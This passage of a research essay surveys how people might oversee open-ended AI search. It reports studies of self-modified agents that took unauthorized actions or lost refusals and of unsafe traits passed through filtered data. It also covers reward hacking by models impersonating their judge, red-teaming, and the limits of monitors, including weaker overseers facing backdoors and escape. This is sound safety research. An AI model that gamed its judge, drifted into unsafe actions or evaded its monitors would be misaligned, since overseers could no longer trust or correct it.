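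These rules show what the committee feared, not how far human understanding has fallen behind. At least one case suggests that understanding can catch up. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that, for a certain kind of puzzle, it is very hard to tell whether a solution can satisfy almost all the conditions or hardly any. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson says that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By early November 2026, Moshkovitz was lecturing on the proof, and Aaronson thought she probably understood it as well as anyone.

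This is encouraging, but the group included some of the few people best able to understand the proof, and they were studying a single result about a question they already knew well. If a search produced such a result every day, there would soon be too few experts to keep up, and its later proofs would build on earlier ones that nobody had yet had time to study.

### Research that experts could still judge

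Most scientific work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so people have to decide whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow. In one recent test, experts made these judgments confidently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission.

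One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyzes tables had changed from the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, as well as processors for experiments. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments without human help.

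The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They criticised small or hand-picked datasets and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. For example, one agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "huge leap". Both reviewers did find a few minor results interesting.

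The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But the papers' faults were plain enough that bias probably did not decide the outcome. A second agent, using a different model, repeated one of the two projects and failed in much the same ways.

Ordinary peer review is much less dependable. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess some of the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Such an acceptance is weak evidence that experts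 judged the work properly.

The reviewers Kirgis and colleagues chose did better because they had already spent months on the same questions and took days over each review. For the same reasons, the study covered only two papers. An open-ended system's most valuable artifacts would be answers to questions nobody had worked on, so no reviewer would have spent months on those questions beforehand.

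The agents' papers were also easier to judge than the answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent the results. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the tests failed. Their prose was dense and heavily qualified, which made the papers harder to read but not much more persuasive. A system trained for years on reviewers' approval might write very differently.

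Finally, both papers were worse than the experts' own. Recognising poor work in one's own field is a different task from judging work beyond one's ability, which the study does not test. AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but because both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether those reviewers could recognise a good one.

### Which artifacts need no human understanding

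People can check some artifacts even without understanding them. The factors of a large number may be extremely difficult to find, but anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying them together. For other artifacts, the available check covers only part of what people need to know, or there is no check at all.

| Artifact | Check that needs no understanding of it | What the check leaves open |
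|---|---|---|
| A proof in a formal language | A program tests every step | Whether the statement means what people think it means |
| The factors of a large number | Multiplying them | What someone could do with them |
| A program with a precise specification | A formal proof that the program meets it | Anything the specification omits |
| A program with a set of tests | Running the tests | How it behaves on other inputs |
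| A walker in a simulated world | The simulator's score | How it behaves outside the simulation |
| A new training task | Code that detects whether an agent has completed it | Whether the task is worth learning, and whether the skill is dangerous |
| A research paper on an open question | None for the paper as a whole | Whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow |
| A general-purpose AI agent | None for its aims | What it will do in new circumstances |

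How strong a check is matters as much as having one. A proof checker covers every step, while tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and Wen and colleagues' programs show how a system can learn to pass simple tests without solving the problem. A search that relied on a weak test, such as Faldor and colleagues' test for whether a robot had completed its task, would check every artifact and still misjudge many of them.

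These checks assess safety only if the standard includes it. Engineers can sometimes specify a safety requirement, such as that a program must never write to files outside one folder or that a simulated robot must never hit a wall. A computer can then verify the program or record the collisions, and people can rely on the result without understanding the rest of the artifact. But nobody knows how to specify "does not deceive people" or "would not help someone build a weapon" precisely enough for a proof. Correctness can also make an artifact more dangerous. For example, a verified proof that a new method factors large numbers quickly would assure criminals that the method could break widely used encryption.

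A developer could limit an open-ended search to outputs that can be checked rigorously, such as formal proofs. The search could then go far beyond human understanding without filling its archive with errors. But a person or a preference model would still have to choose which theorems to build on by judging which are interesting, useful or dangerous, because all verified theorems are equally correct.

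## Why approving an artifact does not settle what follows from it

Even if a person could judge every artifact perfectly, a correct judgment about an agent would not cover its descendants, or even the same agent in new circumstances. The search copies the approved agent, changes the copies and may use the results in conditions that did not exist when the person judged it.

### Three levels of incentive

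Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of incentive in searches that produce agents. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, which normally includes avoiding harm to people. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are the drives that agents acquire if they can learn.

Their case study treats biological evolution as if somebody had run it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence or benefit, yet evolution produced people. Sexual desire, an agent incentive like hunger, led to reproduction until birth control let people have sex without conceiving. An overseer watching early humans could not have told whether they wanted children or only sex, because both desires led to the same behaviour.

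Ecoffet and colleagues think it was good that people's values departed from what evolution rewarded, but standard alignment research treats such a departure as a fault. One reason is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's ability and its goals are independent, so a superintelligent agent could devote itself to making paperclips while fully understanding that this was trivial. If even a slightly wrong objective can be disastrous in a powerful agent, the natural remedy is to match its incentives to human interests as closely as possible, for example with a model of human preferences. In an open-ended search, this remedy could also remove agents whose new values were better than the ones the search rewarded.

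Evolution is weak support for taking that risk. It is a single case, and people judge it by values it helped give them. Agents that outgrew a search designed by people might also be pleased with their new values, while people were horrified. The prospects would be better if moral realism were true and some moral rules were objective facts, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same rules as people. Ecoffet and colleagues mention this possibility, but philosophers dispute it. Either way, an overseer who wants to keep the good departures and remove the bad ones has to judge an agent's values from its behaviour so far.

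### A formula for approvals that do not last

Sheth and colleagues express the problem formally, using their measure of risk, the harm h that an observer expects from a later artifact. With M_t for what the observer has learned up to time t, the estimated risk is

R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t]

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this is no higher than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t″ such that

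R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t″) > ε.

Suppose the risk threshold is 0.01. After 40 artifacts, an observer estimates a risk of 0.002 for the 50th and 0.03 for the 200th. The 50th passes, but this is no reason to trust the 200th. Sheth and colleagues give a parallel condition for alignment with human values.

The formula shows that safety at one time does not guarantee safety later, but it depends on the assumption that a more dangerous artifact will come. An open-ended search need not produce one. It could produce new and learnable poems forever without any of them doing harm. Novelty makes later artifacts harder to predict, so estimates of their harm are less reliable, but it does not make the artifacts more harmful.

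Both estimates also come from the same observer at the same time. In the example, the observer already expects the 200th artifact to be too risky and could stop the search before reaching it. It would be more worrying if the 200th artifact also looked safe in advance and the observer discovered the danger only when the artifact appeared. The published condition does not cover that case, in which R_t(A_t″) ≤ ε but R_t″(A_t″) > ε. The formula defines the worry precisely, but it is not evidence that approvals will fail in practice.

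### Foxes, bees and toads

In the natural cases that Ecoffet and colleagues cite, breeding worked well for the foxes, but the killer bees and cane toads did harm that nobody intended. One difference is that the fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, so no fox was bred just because someone had approved its grandparents. The bees and toads bred in the wild, where nobody chose which of their descendants would breed.

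The foxes are therefore evidence for repeated selection, while the bees and toads show the risk of approving something once and letting it multiply. A search in which a person picks every parent is more like the fox farm, and one in which a person approves an occasional artifact before the program runs for a thousand rounds is more like releasing the toads. Even the fox farm is an easier case for oversight, because foxes breed slowly and cannot redesign themselves. Three cases chosen as illustrations can't show how often either approach fails.

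### When the conditions change

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with software agents that test what happens after an approval. Language models repeatedly revised small programs that carried out actions only if a user had permission. The original program checked permission before every action. A revised program could save money by storing the answer and reusing it until the local permission record changed, and could still pass all the initial tests.

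After four generations, the researchers introduced a new rule, under which permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant did not change the local record. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 took unauthorized actions under the new rule, although they had passed every earlier test. The original program was still correct. Programs optimized by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail to do permitted work, and those optimized by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

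In a further test, Zhang and colleagues ran 48 searches using archive and selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the program ranked artifacts by their old scores, 22 searches kept an unsafe one in use through 100 rounds because the old approvals prevented the search from switching to a correct alternative already in the archive. In a matched comparison over 60 rounds, updating the scores reduced unsafe programs from 22 to 0 on the main tests, and from 25 to 3 on tests that combined events in new ways.

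Building on a faulty artifact also made it harder to repair. Three language models had six generations to fix 42 programs that had already failed. When they edited the current program, 14 were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they went back and edited the original. Most of this difference came from one model.

These tasks had exact rules about permission, so the researchers always knew which programs were unsafe. A person reviewing a general-purpose agent would seldom have such a clear standard. But the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that the same underlying problem is common, because systems often test a change once, when they adopt it, and then rely on that test for each later use, even if the conditions are different.

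### Harm that builds up over many changes

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for drift in agents that learn from their own experience. The language models they used are now old. One coding agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had used. It had refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code beforehand, but refused 54.4 percent with the strategies in its memory. Telling it to treat the memories only as reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

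Safety fell gradually in language models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves, but the decline was sudden in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent stayed stable for about 50 rounds, and a reviewer who checked it at round 50 would have approved it. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed.

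In another experiment, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving how an agent organized its work on programming tasks. Under the resulting plan, the agent wrote three answers and then combined them into one. Someone reading the plan would have had little reason to reject it, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

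Artifacts can also be acceptable one by one but harmful together. In Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues' *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures, and a separate program decided which to keep. Where possible, the program reran earlier cases to check that a rule fixed its failure without damaging anything that had worked. Of the 383 rules it rejected this way, 211 had fixed the failure but made something else worse. A reviewer who checked only whether each rule fixed its failure would have accepted all 211.

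Even this stricter check did not prevent a decline. With GPT-5.6 Luna on a set of everyday computer tasks, the self-modifying agent scored 0.017 higher than an unmodified one in the first quarter of the run and 0.016 lower in the last. Meanwhile, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and every rule had passed its own check. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well. Accumulating rules isn't always harmful, since Tayebati and colleagues saw improvement over time in three of the five set-ups they tracked. They measured reliability rather than values, but a reviewer who approves values one rule at a time could miss the same kind of effect.

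### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Human filtering relies on the assumption that a bad trait will be visible in at least some of the artifacts. Subliminal learning challenges that assumption. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a "teacher" language model to love cats and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any answers that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and occurred mainly when teacher and student shared the same base model.

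Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They examined student models trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent before training. When the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in training, the figure fell to 12.9 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

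*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did produce subliminal learning while training all the parameters of a small model. It also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though this was much weaker. Within the same model, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. This is a concern for a search that trains new models on the outputs of old ones, because the old and new models would often share a base model.

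The trait can be more serious than a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete things and had it write 400 plans for tasks that did not call for deletion, such as listing files. They discarded every plan that mentioned deleting or used a similar word, and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where archiving would also have been reasonable.

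| Agent | First choice was destructive, when planning only | Something destroyed by the end, when actions ran |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to use reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Results varied between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent in the planning test. The students nearly always avoided destruction when a task explicitly prohibited it, and they did not acquire a behavior that the teacher showed only after a trigger phrase. Still, the average effect was large. A second language model read 1,200 of the filtered plans one at a time and found only one to remove, and students trained without that plan were no safer on average.

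Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the trait. The filter may have contributed, since it removed between 39 and 84 percent of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none from the other teachers. Which tasks remained might then have carried information that no single plan contained. This can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred with larger models where the filter removed little. But if the signal can lie in the collection of plans, even a perfect judge of single plans could miss it.

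### Whether reviewing lineages would do better

Reviewers could instead assess a whole line of descent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a record of which artifacts came from which, including any training data that passed between them. When a fault appears, reviewers could measure how many descendants have it, how many steps it has been passed down and how long it took anyone to notice.

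The main advantage is that slow changes become visible. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which each generation loses 1 percent of its safety compliance, so 50 generations lose about 40 percent (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Suppose the first agent follows safety rules in 90 percent of tests. Its child would do so in 89.1 percent, and a reviewer would need about 18,000 tests of each agent to detect the difference reliably. After 50 generations the rate would be 54 percent, and detecting the difference from the first agent would take only about 20 tests of each. Real losses need not be this regular, as the customer-service agent's sudden collapse shows.

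A record of descent would also have helped with the deletion-prone teacher. Reading the filtered plans gave no warning, but knowing which teacher wrote them would have given reviewers a good reason to test the students. The record would also help with a clean-up. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that removing a bad source can leave harmful skills derived from it intact, and the record would show where to look for them.

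But shared ancestry does not prove that a fault was inherited. Two agents may have the same fault because the same flawed test selected both. Gong and colleagues therefore want reviewers to test the descendants, or remove the suspected source and see what changes. They also warn against counting untested descendants as unaffected. Some failures cannot be found by tracing ancestry. The programs that reused old permissions descended from a correct program and passed every test along the way, so only retesting them under the new rule could reveal the problem.

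Gong and colleagues also suggest a way to check the selection, which developers could apply to a human selector. The developers would keep and test the rejected candidates too, then compare the average risk of all candidates with that of the selected ones. If two equally likely candidates act harmfully in 10 and 30 percent of tests, the average is 20 percent, and a person who always picks the second raises it by 10 percentage points.

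Reviewing a lineage takes more work than judging a single artifact. At two hours each, reading an agent's 50 ancestors would take 100 hours. Automatic tests could compare each new agent with the first one with far less work, but people would be judging test results instead of artifacts, and would miss any danger the tests did not cover.

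## Using AI to help people judge

The main response to the limits of human evaluation is to have AI help people judge. In scalable oversight, AI points out an artifact's faults, argues about it, or does part of the checking, leaving the person an easier question to answer.

Suppose an open-ended search produces a new coding agent with several thousand lines of code and a kind of memory no reviewer has seen before. A person has to decide whether the search may build on it. AI could help in several ways, but each relies on an assumption that may not hold for such an unfamiliar agent.

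### Critiques written by AI

In the simplest method, another AI model, the critic, reads the agent's code and lists possible faults, for example that line 812 sends the user's files to an outside server. The reviewer then looks at line 812. This assumes that checking a fault is easier than finding it, which is true of line 812 however strange the rest of the code is. A warning that the new memory will gradually change how the agent treats instructions is harder to check, because no single line can confirm it. The critic may also miss new kinds of fault, so if it reports nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent is safe or the critic failed to detect a fault.

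*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading AI models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, which is a good reason to use several critics. The seven they all missed were omissions of information that Litvak had deleted. To notice an omission, a critic has to know what should be there. Psychology papers follow conventions about what to report, but there are none yet for reporting on an agent with a new kind of memory. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer might have had to read many mistaken complaints to find the 93 correct ones.

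People also have to notice when the AI reviewer is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with an AI judge of teaching videos. Experts caught only 44 percent of the errors that researchers planted in its output, and objected to 10 percent of its correct output. The judge's oversights were again harder to spot than its false claims, as experts caught 40 percent of the false negatives and 51 percent of the false positives.

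AI help has worked better on a familiar task with a fixed standard. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. An AI assistant made them 5.3 percentage points more accurate and saved 24 to 34 percent of their time. Even an unreliable assistant can help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which used models that are now very old, people who chatted with such an assistant did much better than either the assistant or people alone.

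If the critique is too hard to assess, another model could criticise the critique, and so on. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes this, assuming that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and reports experiments with people and AI that support this assumption. But if the first critic misses a fault, a later critic can find it only by examining the artifact itself, which is the difficult task the method was meant to avoid.

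### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, one AI model argues that the search can safely build on the new agent and another argues that it can't. They answer each other over several rounds, and a person reads the exchange and decides. If one debater says a particular function deletes the activity log and the other denies it, the person needs to check only that function.

Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. This assumption can fail for an unfamiliar artifact if the dispute depends on a concept the judge doesn't understand, or if neither debater knows what the artifact will do. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake in it.

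*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each question had one true and one false answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one answer in three turns of at most 100 words. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, whether or not it was true.

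Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with the single model fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The benefit is probably real but modest, because guessing would have scored 50 percent and the debate group started below that, which left it more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Confidence was also useful for identifying correct judgments. Judges who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident.

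In another version, judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. This provides little evidence that a debate about one artifact would help a judge evaluate artifacts derived from it.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that may be due to chance. The accuracy of a small Gemma model fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. This inconsistency is a problem for open-ended search, because people could read only a small share of the debates and AI would have to judge the rest.

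*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points.

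In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Such a test also needs artifacts whose faults are already known, and there would be none for the newest kinds of artifact.

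### Training against a critic

Developers can also use the judge's verdict as a reward in training, but then the system may learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward, r, was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned 1 − r for arguing that the solution was wrong. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

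Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the model's accuracy eventually fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the model's solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and they should stop training.

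The critic could exploit the judge too. In early tests it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting the critic to 150 words solved this, but that leaves little room to explain a subtle fault in thousands of lines of code. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Even so, Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

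These were mathematics problems with definite answers. People may not agree on whether an agent's new memory makes it dangerous, and an AI judge would be worse at telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on such a question.

### Helpers trained on easier tasks

Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, develops AI assistance for human judges in stages. For the new coding agent, people would first judge small tasks that they understand, such as whether a summary describes a short function correctly. A preference model trained on these judgments would train an assistant that summarizes code. Other assistants could learn to write tests or trace where data goes. With their help, people would judge whole programs, and those judgments would train a preference model for harder work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result as a recursive structure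 in which increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful AI systems.

The method assumes that a hard judgment can be divided into easier ones, and that assistants stay reliable on work harder than any that people have checked. Both assumptions might fail for the new agent. It could be dangerous because of how its memory interacts with its other parts, even if every function looks harmless on its own. An assistant trained on ordinary programs might also misdescribe the memory as something familiar, such as a simple list of notes. If people accepted that description, their mistaken approval would become training data for the next assistant.

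### A strong model with weaker teachers

Weak-to-strong training is designed for a judge who will make mistakes. A person or a weaker AI labels many agents as safe or unsafe, and developers train a stronger model on the labels. They hope the stronger model already has a good concept of what makes software dangerous and only needs the labels to identify that concept as the one to apply. It could then judge the new agent better than the original judge can. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Burns and colleagues showing that supervision from weak models can bring out a stronger model's abilities.

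Training a stronger model on a weaker teacher's labels assumes that the model will learn what the labels were meant to express and not copy the teacher's mistakes. This is plausible if the mistakes are scattered. If the teacher mislabels one agent in five at random, the errors follow no simple rule that the model could learn. But if the teacher approves every agent whose harm appears only after a month, "the teacher would approve this" fits the labels better than "this is safe", and a capable model can learn to predict approval instead of safety.

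Mistakes about a new kind of artifact are likely to be systematic, because reviewers have the same gaps in their experience. Collecting more labels from them would not help. What the stronger model has learned about danger also may not cover a mechanism absent from its training data.

### When a system outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight success changes with the gap in ability between overseer and overseen. They used four games and rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

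1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins 50 percent of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9 percent of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. Each model also had a general rating, based on public comparisons of chatbots, which the researchers used to estimate how fast skill at each role rises with general ability. The table shows the estimated success rates against a system whose general rating is 400 points higher.

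| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for debate is much less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses succeeds half the time, while guessing almost never works in the other games. Deciding whether a search may build on a new coding agent is more like looking for a backdoor than choosing between two answers. In the backdoor game, the attackers' skill also rose faster with general ability than the overseers' did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor.

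The estimates cover oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. All the steps must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, but overseeing is enough easier than escaping oversight to give an overseer an 800-point advantage over an equally capable system. If skill at both roles rises point for point with general ability, direct oversight has a 50 percent chance of success. With two steps of 400 points, the chance is 91 percent at each step and 83 percent overall. Five steps give 88 percent overall, but eight give only 87 because there are more chances to fail.

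Extra steps do not help if the two roles are equally difficult. With a gap of 400 points, direct oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time, while oversight in two steps succeeds only 6 percent of the time. A chain of overseers can therefore help only when overseeing is already the easier role. An open-ended search might move from artifacts that are easy to oversee to artifacts that are hard to oversee, and a plan based on the earlier artifacts would then fail.

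Open-ended search also continues indefinitely, so oversight has to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half-life" for this situation, the number of rounds after which the chance of having lost control reaches 50 percent. If oversight fails 1 percent of the time, independently each round, and any failure is permanent, the half-life is about 69 rounds. Some failures would be reversible, but others might recur because the system learned from them, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

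The models in this study are now old, and the researchers told them to act as adversaries, so the study's success rates do not predict results for today's systems. The reasoning about chains depends less on the particular models, but it assumes that their ratings can represent the relevant abilities.

### Searching for an AI's failures

Researchers can also use open-ended search to look for failures in AI systems, the kind of automated testing that Clune's essay relied on. Rainbow Teaming, introduced by Samvelyan and colleagues in 2024, uses an archive like that of MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model behave badly. Each cell combines a type of harm, such as fraud, with a style of attack, such as role play. The program picks a prompt from the archive, has a language model vary it and tries the new prompt on the model under test. A judging model then compares the answer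 with the one produced by the prompt already in the new prompt's cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt led to the worse answer.

For the new coding agent, the cells might cover deleting files, leaking passwords and disabling logs, each under several kinds of instruction. The reviewer would get concrete failures and could rerun each one without having to understand the agent's memory.

Automated Capability Discovery, which Lu, Hu and Clune introduced in 2025, leaves the categories more open. One AI model acts as a scientist, inventing tasks for the model under test, checking which ones that model can do and using the results to invent more. It then summarizes the abilities and failures it found. This could reveal a danger that nobody had defined a category for.

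Both methods assume that the judging model can recognise failures. If it mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, a person can discard the example. Mistaking a harmful answer for a harmless one is worse, because the program discards the example and nobody sees it. This is more likely with an unfamiliar artifact, whose failures may not resemble any the model can detect. Because the model can miss failures, a search that finds none is only weak evidence of safety.

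The results can also go out of date as the search continues. Sheth and colleagues cite Rainbow Teaming as a model for testing open-ended AI, but they want tests that follow the whole process as it runs. For example, testers could create environments that encourage dangerous artifacts and see whether the search builds on them. They accept that open-ended methods can make AI more robust but warn that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.

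### Overseers that evolve with the system

A fixed overseer will eventually encounter artifacts that are entirely new to it. Sheth and colleagues propose evolving overseers that would learn to assess new kinds of artifact and adjust how much uncertainty they tolerate. These overseers could also simulate where the search might go next and warn people before it got there.

Some evidence suggests that overseers need to keep learning. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train along with the solver worked no better than having no critic. The overseer may also have to be as large as the system it judges. *TraceForge* (2026) describes training one model to imitate the reasoning of a family of AI models and a second model, the detector, to tell the imitations from the originals. When the detector was smaller than the imitator, it soon learned shortcuts. It did well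 on test examples but gave the imitator nothing to learn from, so the developers used a detector at least as large as the imitator.

After five rounds of training the two models together, a judge gave the imitations an average authenticity score of 0.68 and genuine reasoning 0.66. Choosing the best of four imitations raised their score to 0.82. An imitation can't be more authentic than the original, so the score was measuring something other than authenticity. Training an overseer alongside the system does not prevent this kind of over-optimization.

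Another way to keep up is to have the system assess itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude models at Anthropic assess each conversation for misuse right after they respond. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger automatic check rated potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the most serious ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The assessments improve as the models do. Anthropic uses the method as one layer among several. But it looks for harmful requests from users, and an agent that had acquired harmful aims of its own might not report them.

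If an overseer is itself open-ended, it needs checking too. People could try, but they would face the evaluation limit again. In *EduPanel*, experts missed more than half of an AI judge's planted errors, even in their own field. Another AI could check the overseer, but that would add another step to the chain.

A more practical check is to plant artifacts with known faults among those the overseer reviews and measure how many it catches. Developers could require each new version of the overseer to pass this test before replacing the old one. They would have to keep some faults secret, or the overseer might learn to recognise the test. Waiting for each version to pass would also leave the overseer temporarily lagging behind the system it reviews, and planted faults can only represent dangers that people already know about.

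Several overseers could also check one another, but they should not all be copies of one model. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, then let them discuss the answer. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26 percent of the time and a wrong one 18 percent. When the panels mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. In varied panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Requiring three copies of the same model to agree reduced accuracy, so developers should probably collect separate votes and involve a person when the judges disagree.

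Even a good panel would not solve the problem Hughes and colleagues raised, that an AI may keep learning from a system after people can no longer follow it. From then on, people would be trusting the overseer based on its record with older artifacts.

### Reading a model's internal activity

When an artifact is an AI model, or contains one, researchers can examine its internal activity as well as its output. In interpretability research, they try to work out what that activity represents. This work could expose an agent that behaves well only because it recognises a test, which its answers alone would not reveal.

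Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand completely how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. One of Lindsey's reasons for Anthropic's change is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both developments weaken another suggestion by Sheth and colleagues, that open-ended systems should write out their reasoning so that overseers can audit it.

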